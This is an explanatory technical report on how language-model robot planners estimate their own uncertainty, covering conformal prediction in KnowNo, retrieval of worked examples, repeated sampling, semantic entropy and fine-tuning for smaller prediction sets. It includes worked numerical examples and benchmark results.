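# How robot planners built on language models estimate their own uncertainty with retrieved knowledge

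## What a robot planner can be uncertain about

A language-model planner uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn an everyday request into steps for a robot. If someone asks for a snack, the model writes out which object the robot should pick up and where it should take it. Language models suit this job because they contain a lot of common knowledge about kitchens and offices that engineers would otherwise have to program by hand. But they word wrong steps as confidently as right ones, and a robot that follows a wrong step can break things or hurt someone. A planner therefore needs to estimate its own uncertainty to decide whether the robot should act, ask a person or refuse.

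Some robot planners estimate their own uncertainty by retrieving stored text relevant to the task, such as worked examples or a map of the home, and checking their possible actions against it. How much this can help depends on what the planner is uncertain about, because stored facts can resolve only some doubts.

### From a request to a movement

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a pipeline called KnowNo that several later systems build on. Its language model works only from text. An object detector, or in some experiments the experimenters, supplies a list of the objects present, which the model receives along with the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model then writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", in case none of them fits. Once the planner has chosen a step,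 a separate low-level controller carries it out. For simple tabletop tasks, the controller calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to the object. In the kitchen experiments, a trained neural network controlled most of the movement using camera images.

A language model generates text by predicting likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can write a candidate plan that is very likely as English but wrong for the counter in front of the robot. Ren and colleagues note that some earlier planners referred to objects absent from the scene or called control functions that did not exist.

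Planners have improved a great deal since then. On *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.1% at breaking a task down into subgoals. Scores on other tests are lower. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) checked plans from six language models against a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and even the best models produced at most 17% error-free plans. It focused mainly on latent failures, mistakes that spoil the result without stopping the plan or triggering an error message. *WatchAct* (2026) asks for a plan from a video and an instruction. The best model got 36.8% right, while human annotators got 97.1%. These benchmarks measure different things, and an error-free plan is a stricter requirement than a correct list of subgoals. Still, the scores vary so widely that competence on one kind of task is weak evidence of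 competence on another.

### Two bowls and two sodas

Ren and colleagues open with an example that this report uses throughout. A robot stands at a kitchen counter with a microwave, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl. The user says "place the bowl in the microwave". The instruction fits both bowls, and a planner that doesn't know metal is unsafe in a microwave has no good reason to choose one over the other. A wrong guess could ruin the microwave or start a fire. Once the planner has that fact, it is no longer uncertain, and the robot can put the plastic bowl in without asking the user anything further.

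Suppose there are a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter, and the user says "bring me a soda" with one of the two in mind. Knowing every fact about soft drinks wouldn't help the planner work out which one, because only the user can say.

The doubt about the bowls is *epistemic uncertainty*: it comes from what the planner does not know, and more knowledge could remove it. The doubt about the sodas is *task ambiguity*: the instruction fits several actions, and only the user can say which is meant. Retrieved knowledge should shrink epistemic uncertainty and leave task ambiguity alone. If the planner retrieves a note about metal in microwaves, its confidence should move to the plastic bowl. If it retrieves a note about soft drinks, Coke and Pepsi should stay level and the robot should still ask. A planner that grows more confident in both scenes has picked up some unfounded confidence along the way.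 (A record of what this particular user usually drinks would be a fair exception, since it carries information about the user.)

Real instructions are harder to classify than this pair. Ren and colleagues present the bowls as a case where the planner should ask. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), whose system IntroPlan retrieves worked examples of reasoning, classes the same scene among instructions that become clear once the planner considers safety. Both readings are defensible, and which one applies depends on whether the planner knows the fact about metal. Liang and colleagues also include mixed cases, such as a counter with a stainless steel, a plastic and a ceramic bowl. Knowledge rules out the steel bowl but cannot settle which of the two safe bowls to use.

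The soda scene depends just as much on what the user has in mind, which the text doesn't state. Liang and colleagues distinguish "Bring me that soda", where the user means one particular drink, from the similarly worded "Bring me a cola", where either drink will do and asking which one would waste time. In the running example, the user always wants one specific can.

Sometimes a robot planner lacks a fact about its surroundings. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to "Pick up the toy car from under the table" when it cannot see whether the car is there. This uncertainty is epistemic, but the sensible way to resolve it is for the robot to move and look. Retrieved worked examples would not help much, though an up-to-date map of the home might.

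The robot can also fail after the planner chooses the right action, for example if the planner picks the plastic bowl and the gripper drops it. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiments, KnowNo produced a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in 76%. In a tabletop sorting task, the figures were 76% and 74%. A fact about metal or an answer from the user would not have prevented these failures.

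Only some execution failures are due to chance. *LogLook* (2026) tested a frontier model as planner on 800 simulated episodes. The system solved 81.9% when the planner handed subgoals to a learned controller and 93.5% when the planner controlled the robot directly. On a peg-insertion task, the learned controller succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes even when the simulator supplied the subgoals. A planner with access to the controller's track record could predict such regular failures. *TouchWorld* (2026) distinguishes a step that is wrong for the scene from a correct step that lies outside what the controller learned in training. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) matches the remedy to the source of uncertainty, with a question to the user when the request is ambiguous and retraining when the controller can't do the task. The term "chance failure" is best kept for variation between attempts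 when the plan is right and the controller can normally carry it out.

### Why the papers disagree about the terms

Statisticians traditionally distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the data and cannot be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this distinction fails once a system can ask questions. The uncertainty of the robot in front of the two sodas looks aleatoric because nothing it has received so far shows which one the user wants, but it also looks epistemic because a single question would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in an underspecified request is strictly neither, and that no knowledge base, however large, can remove it through training, because the user has provided too little information. This is a good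 reason to use a separate term, task ambiguity, for this kind of uncertainty.

Many researchers do not separate task ambiguity from epistemic uncertainty. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the CURE method, counts unclear instructions as epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) does the same with ambiguous user intentions. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty for robot controllers and treats it as a good sign that most of the estimates rise when the instruction gets vaguer while the camera image stays the same. In this report's terms, those estimates respond at least partly to task ambiguity.

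If researchers count ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty and report that retrieval lowered that uncertainty, some of the drop may come from scenes like the two sodas, where the planner should have stayed uncertain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell types of uncertainty apart, which they consider a concern for safety-critical use.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tries to separate uncertainty about the action from uncertainty about the request. At each step, the model writes one number for its confidence in the action and another for how much the request leaves open. A single low number could mean a hard task or an unclear request, and these call for different responses. Matsnev tested the method on simulated household tasks, half of them with a detail removed ("put a mug somewhere"). Averaged over five language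 models, the two-number prompt improved the F1 score by 73% over a one-number prompt. This score combines how often the agent's questions were warranted with how many of the unclear requests it caught. However, average task success across all five benchmarks in the study fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the models used part of their reasoning to consider whether the request was clear.

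### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty estimate can be good in two ways. A planner is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it gets 80% of tasks right when its confidence is 0.8. *Ranking* is a weaker requirement, met whenever riskier tasks get higher uncertainty than safer ones.

An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. A planner faces 100 tasks. It reports confidence of 0.99 on 50 easy ones and succeeds on 35 of them, then reports 0.95 on 50 hard ones and succeeds on 20. It has put the two groups in the right order, and it is wildly overconfident about both. The usual measure of the second problem is expected calibration error. It sorts tasks into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

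$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The gaps here are 0.29 and 0.55, so the error is 0.42, where zero would be perfect. A planner that reported 0.55 on each of the 100 tasks would have zero error, since it succeeds on 55 of them, but its score would be useless for deciding when to ask because it would be the same for every task.

Overconfidence of this size is realistic. Matsnev found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five benchmarks under every prompting method tried, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev measured ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the standard household benchmark, a score computed only from the number of steps the agent had taken reached 0.96 to 0.99, as good as or better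 than the product of the agent's own confidence values, because long runs had mostly gone wrong. A high ranking score therefore does not by itself show that the model can judge its own reliability.

Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how a developer uses the confidence score. A developer with labelled example tasks can rely largely on good ranking, because they can look for the confidence level above which errors are rare enough and let the robot act only there. Conformal prediction, the statistical method in KnowNo, is a disciplined way to set this threshold. Without labelled examples, the developer has to treat the score as a probability, so it needs to be calibrated. Yin and colleagues evaluate CURE by ranking and note that its values need a further step to match actual success rates, so a CURE uncertainty of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure.

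### Finding the relevant entry

Retrieval needs a way to pick, from perhaps hundreds of stored entries, the few that bear on the present task. The common method is text embedding. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths:

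$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "place the bowl in the microwave" have the vector (4, 3), and let the knowledge base hold three entries with invented vectors:

| Stored instruction | Vector | Cosine similarity |
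|---|---|---|
| "Heat the steel pot in the microwave", with a note that metal is unsafe there | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| "Put the bowl in the drawer" | (5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| "Bring me a drink" | (−3, 4) | 0/25 = 0 |

A planner that retrieves the top entry gets the note about metal, and the program pastes it into the prompt before the new task. The entry about the drawer ranks fairly close because it also mentions a bowl. With a slightly different embedding, it could rank first, and the prompt would then contain an example that is worded similarly but doesn't help with the danger.

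IntroPlan works this way at a larger scale, using an embedding network called Sentence-BERT to retrieve the three closest of 400 entries. The search compares only instructions, not scene descriptions, so "place the bowl in the microwave" retrieves the same entries whether the counter holds a metal and a plastic bowl or two plastic ones. The language model then has to determine whether a retrieved example applies.

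Checks of this kind compete with three other sources of confidence:

- **Output-probability confidence** comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its possible next tokens, which many commercial services do not reveal.
- **Sampled-answer confidence** measures how often repeated runs of the model give the same answer, at the cost of all those extra runs.
- **Stated confidence** is a number or word that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is.
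- **Checks against retrieved knowledge** compare the candidate actions with stored text, and either rule some of them out or change the confidence that one of the other methods then reads off.

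## KnowNo: confidence from the probabilities of answer letters

Estimating confidence from output probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because a language model already calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens before it writes one. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in November 2023, uses these probabilities to decide whether a robot should act or ask for help. IntroPlan keeps most of this procedure and adds retrieved examples.

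### Why KnowNo scores letters instead of sentences

A planner could score each candidate action by the probability of the whole sentence that describes it. The model gives every token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a sentence with $k$ tokens is the product:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

No factor is larger than 1, so the product shrinks as the sentence grows. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a four-token description of an action would score 0.41, and a twelve-token description of the same action would score 0.07. The planner would favor short sentences for a reason unrelated to the task. Paraphrases cause a related problem. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" describe the same action, but each gets its own probability.

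KnowNo avoids both problems by turning the plan into a multiple-choice question. The program shuffles the model's four candidate actions and the catch-all fifth option, labels them A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The score of an action is the probability of its letter, so every option is scored on a single token. The worked examples in the prompt also lead the model to propose options that differ in meaning, which keeps paraphrases from splitting the probability.

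Ren and colleagues tested whether this matters on a simulated tabletop with three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name or colour ("receptacle" for a bowl), about direction ("next to") or about quantity ("a few blocks"). They compared three scores, keeping the rest of the method the same: the letter probability, the raw sentence probability, and perplexity, which averages over the tokens to correct for length. The table shows the share of tasks on which the robot asked for help, at a target success rate of 85%.

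| What was vague | Variance in option length | Letter | Whole sentence | Sentence, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name or colour | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Direction | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring whole sentences made the robot ask more questions in every setting. When instructions used vague numbers, the options varied most in length, and the average prediction set grew from 2.17 to 4.06 of the five options. Correcting for length didn't help, which suggests that length wasn't the whole problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate, and the last column supports this.

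### From probabilities to a prediction set

Letter probabilities can be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction gets around this by measuring how the model's probabilities behave on tasks with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $N$ example tasks of the kind the robot will face and label the correct option in each. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each example the score $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. A model that gave the correct letter 0.9 gets a score of 0.1, and a high score means that the model did badly.
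3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$ and take the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil / N$ quantile of the scores. In other words, sort them from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For each new task, keep every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$. These options are the prediction set. If it contains exactly one, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks.

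Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks. For an error rate of 0.15, the rank is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the cut-off is the 341st smallest score.

The reason this works is surprisingly simple. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* sets it out as an argument about ranks, in an overview from 2025. Put the score of the new task's correct option in line with the 400 old scores. If the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st smallest old score is then 341/401, or 85.04%. Whenever that happens, the correct option has a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$ and is in the set. This gives the guarantee:

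$$P\bigl(y_{\text{test}} \in C(x_{\text{test}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, but it requires the tasks to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old tasks and the new one is equally likely. Developers can break this condition by accident when they clean up their data. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) points out that removing the calibration examples that the model got wrong invalidates the guarantee.

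The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might draw, and some sets give less. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly than the target requires, so that 99 in 100 calibration sets would still meet it. Under their formula, a developer with 400 examples who wants 85% has to calibrate for about 89%, which moves the cut-off from the 341st smallest score to the 357th.

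For the metal and plastic bowls, suppose that the cut-off score turned out to be 0.85, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.15. (That this equals the error rate is a coincidence, since the threshold depends on how the model did on the calibration tasks.) The probabilities here are invented:

| Option | Probability | At least 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | yes |
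| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | yes |
| The other three options together | 0.07 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. With the same probabilities but a cut-off score of 0.55, the threshold would have been 0.45, only the plastic bowl would have remained, and the robot would have acted without asking.

### Plans with several steps

The rank argument fails for a plan with several steps, because what the robot sees at step two depends on what it did at step one. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one example and compute its score from the lowest probability the model gives to the correct option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a three-step task, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Calibration then works as before, with 400 sequences instead of 400 single decisions.

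At run time, the robot sees only one step at a time, so the planner applies the same threshold at each step. This is equivalent to judging the full sequence, since the lowest probability in the sequence clears the threshold exactly when all of them do. The guarantee holds even if an early wrong action takes the robot into situations unlike any in the calibration set. If the correct option is in the prediction set at every step, the robot either takes it or learns it from the user. If it is missing at some step, the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

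The lowest confidence across a task's steps tends to fall as the task gets longer. This lowers the threshold and leaves more options in each set, so the robot asks for help more often.

When an instruction such as "bring me a cola" has several right answers, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option the model rates highest, and the guarantee covers only that option. In multi-step tasks, the user must then choose the highest-ranked acceptable option from the robot's list, which is a slightly unnatural requirement.

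### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with other ways of deciding when to ask:

- **Simple Set** uses the same letter probabilities. It adds options from the most to the least probable until their sum passes the target.
- **Prompt Set** has the model write out the set of possibly correct options itself.
- **Binary** has the model propose one action and then label itself "Certain" or "Uncertain".
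- **No Help** always takes the most probable option.

A fifth baseline, Ensemble Set, relies on repeated runs of the model.

KnowNo and Simple Set differ most when the model is fairly sure. Suppose it gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.12. Simple Set has to add the metal bowl to get past its 85% target, so the robot asks. KnowNo with the threshold of 0.15 keeps only the plastic bowl.

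In simulation, the researchers ran 200 trials for each method and each of the three kinds of vagueness, with Google's PaLM-2L as the language model. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall, while the other methods drifted further from it as the instructions got vaguer. Prompt Set did worst, with only 35% success when the direction was vague. Binary did well at some success levels, but developers can't set how many errors it should tolerate. At the same success rate, KnowNo's help rate was as much as 24% lower than Simple Set's, and Ren and colleagues report an overall reduction of 10 to 24% against the baselines.

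They also ran two main experiments on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the prompt revealed. Each method had 50 trials, with three items per trial. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first found the setting at which Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so its targets are lower.

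| Task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 100% |
| Sorting | No Help | none | 41% | 38% | none | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
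| Kitchen | No Help | none | 62% | 51% | none | 0% |

KnowNo hit its planning targets almost exactly and reduced requests for help by 14 percentage points in the kitchen task. In the sorting task, the reduction was 8 points per trial and 14 points per step (58% of steps instead of 72%). The robot still asked for help in two-thirds of kitchen trials and nearly all sorting trials. The researchers deliberately filled the tasks with ambiguity, so these figures don't predict how often a robot would interrupt people at home. In a further test with a two-armed robot, where every instruction was ambiguous, the help rate was 92%.

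The kitchen planner also ran on two other language models, without the robot. A version of PaLM-2L trained to follow instructions gave nearly the same results with smaller sets. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of what the options were. KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of trials, but the help rate rose to 86%, against 67% with PaLM-2L. The letter bias distorted the probabilities, which led to higher scores on the calibration tasks. Those scores lowered the threshold and let more options into each set, so the planner asked the user for help more often.

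### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds even when the probabilities are uninformative. If a model gave each of the five letters 0.2 on every task, the threshold would be 0.2, and the robot would meet any target success rate by keeping all five options and asking for help every time. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee "does not by itself give small sets", because the size of a set depends on how well the scores rank the true option above the false ones. KnowNo's success rate is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the underlying confidence. The help rate at a fixed success rate is a much better measure, and a better basis for comparing KnowNo with later methods that claim to improve on it.

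The 85% is also an average over tasks. A planner could cover 95% of 300 easy tasks and 55% of 100 hard ones and still reach 85% over the 400. Errors can also be concentrated in the trials where the robot acts without asking. KnowNo's plans were wrong in 13% of kitchen trials, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials. If all the errors fell in that 33%, 39% of the decisions the robot made alone would have been wrong. This is a worst case, since a set with several options can also miss the right one, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

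An example from Ren and colleagues shows how a robot can satisfy the guarantee by luck. A Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips stood on the counter, and the user said "put the soda in the drawer", though there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it", which happened to be what the user wanted. Ren and colleagues describe this as a bias of the model towards top drawers, but the instruction didn't single out the Coke either. The model was confident despite the ambiguity, and the trial counted as a success with no help needed.

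The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is correct, that the controller can carry out the chosen step and that the user answers truthfully, none of which is certain in practice. The object detector in the sorting experiment often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers kept such items out of the same scene. This was a sensible way to isolate the planner, but the guarantee doesn't cover scenes where those items appear together. In the kitchen, the controller succeeded only about 86% of the time.

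The formula's guarantee no longer holds once the robot meets tasks unlike those in the calibration set, and a change to the prompt can be enough to break it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models that see other models' answers before giving their own. When those answers were unanimous and wrong, coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions had not changed. On items where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the average that a developer would monitor stayed at 76%. A developer who adds retrieved notes to a planner's prompt should therefore calibrate again with the notes included.

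*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly remedies this by giving more weight to calibration examples whose prompts resemble the new one. This improved coverage on a benchmark of exam questions when the subject changed, but the method still needs some examples that resemble the new task.

Finally, KnowNo counts all errors equally, so fetching Pepsi for someone who wanted Coke is as bad as putting the metal bowl in the microwave. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) criticises conformal planners for this and instead chooses between acting, asking and refusing by expected cost. In its main setting, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking an unnecessary question costs 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities,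 which conformal prediction was designed not to require.

### Teams of robots

KnowNo plans for one robot. The simplest way to extend it to several is to treat the team as a single robot that performs joint actions, but the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) give each robot 28 possible actions in a simulated home, so two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. Having the model shortlist four joint actions, as KnowNo does for single actions, doesn't solve the problem. With GPT-3.5, the shortlist contained a valid option in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten.

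The planner S-ATLAS has the robots choose one after another. Each robot's prompt includes the choices the others have already made, and each robot gets a separate prediction set from its own 28 actions. The calibration score is KnowNo's weakest-step score, taken over every robot at every step. Separate sets also let a user see which robot needs help, which a joint prediction set would obscure.

In 110 test scenarios with up to fifteen robots, GPT-3.5 as planner completed 94.6% of missions at a target of 90%, with help on 4.4% of decisions. At the same target, the help rate was 8.9% with Llama 3 8B and 25% with the older Llama 2 7B. The guarantee was the same for all three, but models with lower-quality probabilities needed help more often. In a smaller comparison with two robots and Llama 3 8B, S-ATLAS needed help on 8% of decisions at the 90% target, compared with 30% for the joint version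 of KnowNo, and planned in 4 minutes instead of 24.

S-ATLAS can also try a different order of robots before asking a person for help. In one scenario, a robot had to choose between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, the prediction set contained only the fridge. Reordering worked in two of five scenarios. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration sequences also vary the order. However, retrying until only one option remains favours orders in which the model is confident, whether or not it is right. The main experiments did not use reordering.

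### Training the model for smaller sets

Since the help rate depends on the probabilities, developers can also try to improve the probabilities themselves. Ren and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-3, meaning to train it further on their own tasks, but it only memorised the examples. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, had more success by building the conformal threshold into the training. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

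$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \psi(p_y, \delta)\,[\,p_{\max} - \delta\,]_+$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct action a higher probability. The other term is a penalty, averaged over the training examples. Here $\delta$ is the current threshold, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct action and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The factor $\psi$ is close to 1 if $p_y$ is above the threshold and close to 0 if it isn't, and the bracket is zero unless $p_{\max}$ is also above the threshold. The penalty therefore applies only when the set contains the correct action and at least one wrong one. For the bowls, with a threshold of 0.15, it would be 0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. The training program recalculates the threshold at intervals as the model changes.

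The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". At each step, the model chose one of six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. These are the results on 400 new missions at a target of 95%:

| Model | Average set size | Steps with a question | Missions without any question |
|---|---|---|---|
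| Before fine-tuning | 6.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.14 | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 1.11 | 9.7% | 49.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was the useless planner described above, which included all six actions in every set and so had perfect coverage. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the conformal penalty removes about a quarter of the remaining questions. The penalty's benefit varies with the coverage target. The help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% at a target of 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%. On 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6.0%, and coverage stayed above the target without new calibration. This was a fairly mild change, because the four mission types were the same as in training.

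The missions name the object to fetch, so the model's uncertainty was mostly about how to get there, which training can properly remove. In the two-soda example, the penalty would be zero if the model committed to one can, even if it guessed wrong half the time. The cross-entropy term counteracts this and is much stronger than the penalty at the weight of 0.1 that worked best here, but the grid world does not test what happens with ambiguous requests.

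*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses a method better suited to such requests. Its model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judges the options separately under each one. Combining these judgments with the probabilities of the meanings gives the probabilities used for conformal prediction. In tests with a robot arm, this method reached the 85% coverage target and balanced coverage against questions better than scores that the model stated directly. Adding step-by-step reasoning before the scores often made the results worse, with questions on nearly 100% of tasks, because the model treated almost every request as ambiguous.

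### Models that hide their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probabilities of the answer letters, and developers often can't get them. Of the six model configurations that Derner tested in November 2026, only the open-weight Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning step switched off returned usable token probabilities. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* used Gemini 3 Flash to describe videos but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the options, because it still returned token probabilities. With models that don't return these probabilities, a planner has to estimate confidence from the answers alone.

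## Confidence from repeated sampling

Repeated sampling estimates confidence using only the model's answers. If 12 of 20 runs put the plastic bowl in the microwave, that action gets a confidence of 12/20, or 0.6. This method assumes that a model with a firm basis for its answer will keep giving it, while a model that is guessing will give different ones.

Answers can differ between runs only if something varies, usually the random choice of tokens, which developers control with a setting called temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38, the odds are about 1.4 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the answers follow those odds. At 0.5, the odds are squared to about 2.1 to 1, and near zero the model picks the plastic bowl almost every time. Lowering the temperature makes the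 answers agree more without giving the model any new information about the bowls, so agreement rates are comparable only at the same temperature.

A program can also vary the prompt by drawing different worked examples, shuffling the list of objects or rewording the instruction. This tests whether the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter.

### Counting meanings instead of sentences

Free-text answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. If group $c$ has probability $p_c$, the semantic entropy is:

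$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A discrete version, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, uses the share of samples in each group instead and works about as well.

Take 20 invented samples for the two bowls, with 12 that put the plastic bowl in the microwave, 7 that put the metal bowl in and 1 that puts a bowl in the drawer. The shares are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05:

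$$SE = 0.306 + 0.367 + 0.150 \approx 0.82 \text{ nats}$$

Nats are the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Twenty identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and three equally common answers would give 1.10. If the program counted wordings instead of meanings, and the 12 plastic-bowl answers came in three wordings, split 5, 4 and 3, the entropy would be 1.47.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.790 at predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wordings. The grouping sometimes failed, as when the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, although either would probably have been acceptable. A robot planner would face the same difficulty with "the bowl" and "the plastic bowl",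 which mean the same thing only if there is one bowl on the counter. The model that judges whether answers match therefore needs information about the scene as well as the answers.

The number also doesn't indicate where the uncertainty comes from. An even split gives 0.69 nats whether it is between the two bowls or between Coke and Pepsi. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, while *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

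### Sampling under different prompts

Ensemble Set, the sampling baseline that Ren and colleagues compared with KnowNo, runs the model 20 times with randomly drawn worked examples in the prompt. It uses the share of runs that choose each letter as that letter's probability, and builds the prediction set as Simple Set does. On the simulated tabletop, Ensemble Set had a high success rate with little help when the developer tolerated more errors.

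Repeated sampling has two drawbacks. It takes 20 times as much computation, which is why Ren and colleagues left it out of the robot experiments. And in some scenes, none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so it got a probability of zero. Beyond a certain help rate, asking more questions no longer improved success. A model that chooses the right action in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of missing it in all 20. KnowNo can still recover in such cases, because an option whose letter has a probability of only 0.02 enters the prediction set if the threshold is low enough.

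Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, use varied prompts to sort commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. CLARA runs the model 15 times per command, each time with a random selection of worked examples and a shuffled list of objects. The prompt also tells the model to consider the ambiguity of the goal. The program then picks out the key words in each answer, such as the object to grasp, turns them into word vectors and averages the distances between all pairs of runs:

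$$\sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl\lVert g(y_i^k)-g(y_j^k)\bigr\rVert$$

Here $H$ is the number of runs, $K$ is the number of key words per answer, and $g$ maps a word to its vector. In Park and colleagues' example, the command is "pick a block" and three runs produce the answers yellow, red and blue. The distances between these words are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the score is about 2.2.

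The threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores on commands known to be clear, so CLARA wrongly flags about one in five clear commands. For each flagged command, CLARA describes the robot's abilities to the model and asks whether the robot can do the task. If the answer contains "yes", CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user a question. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

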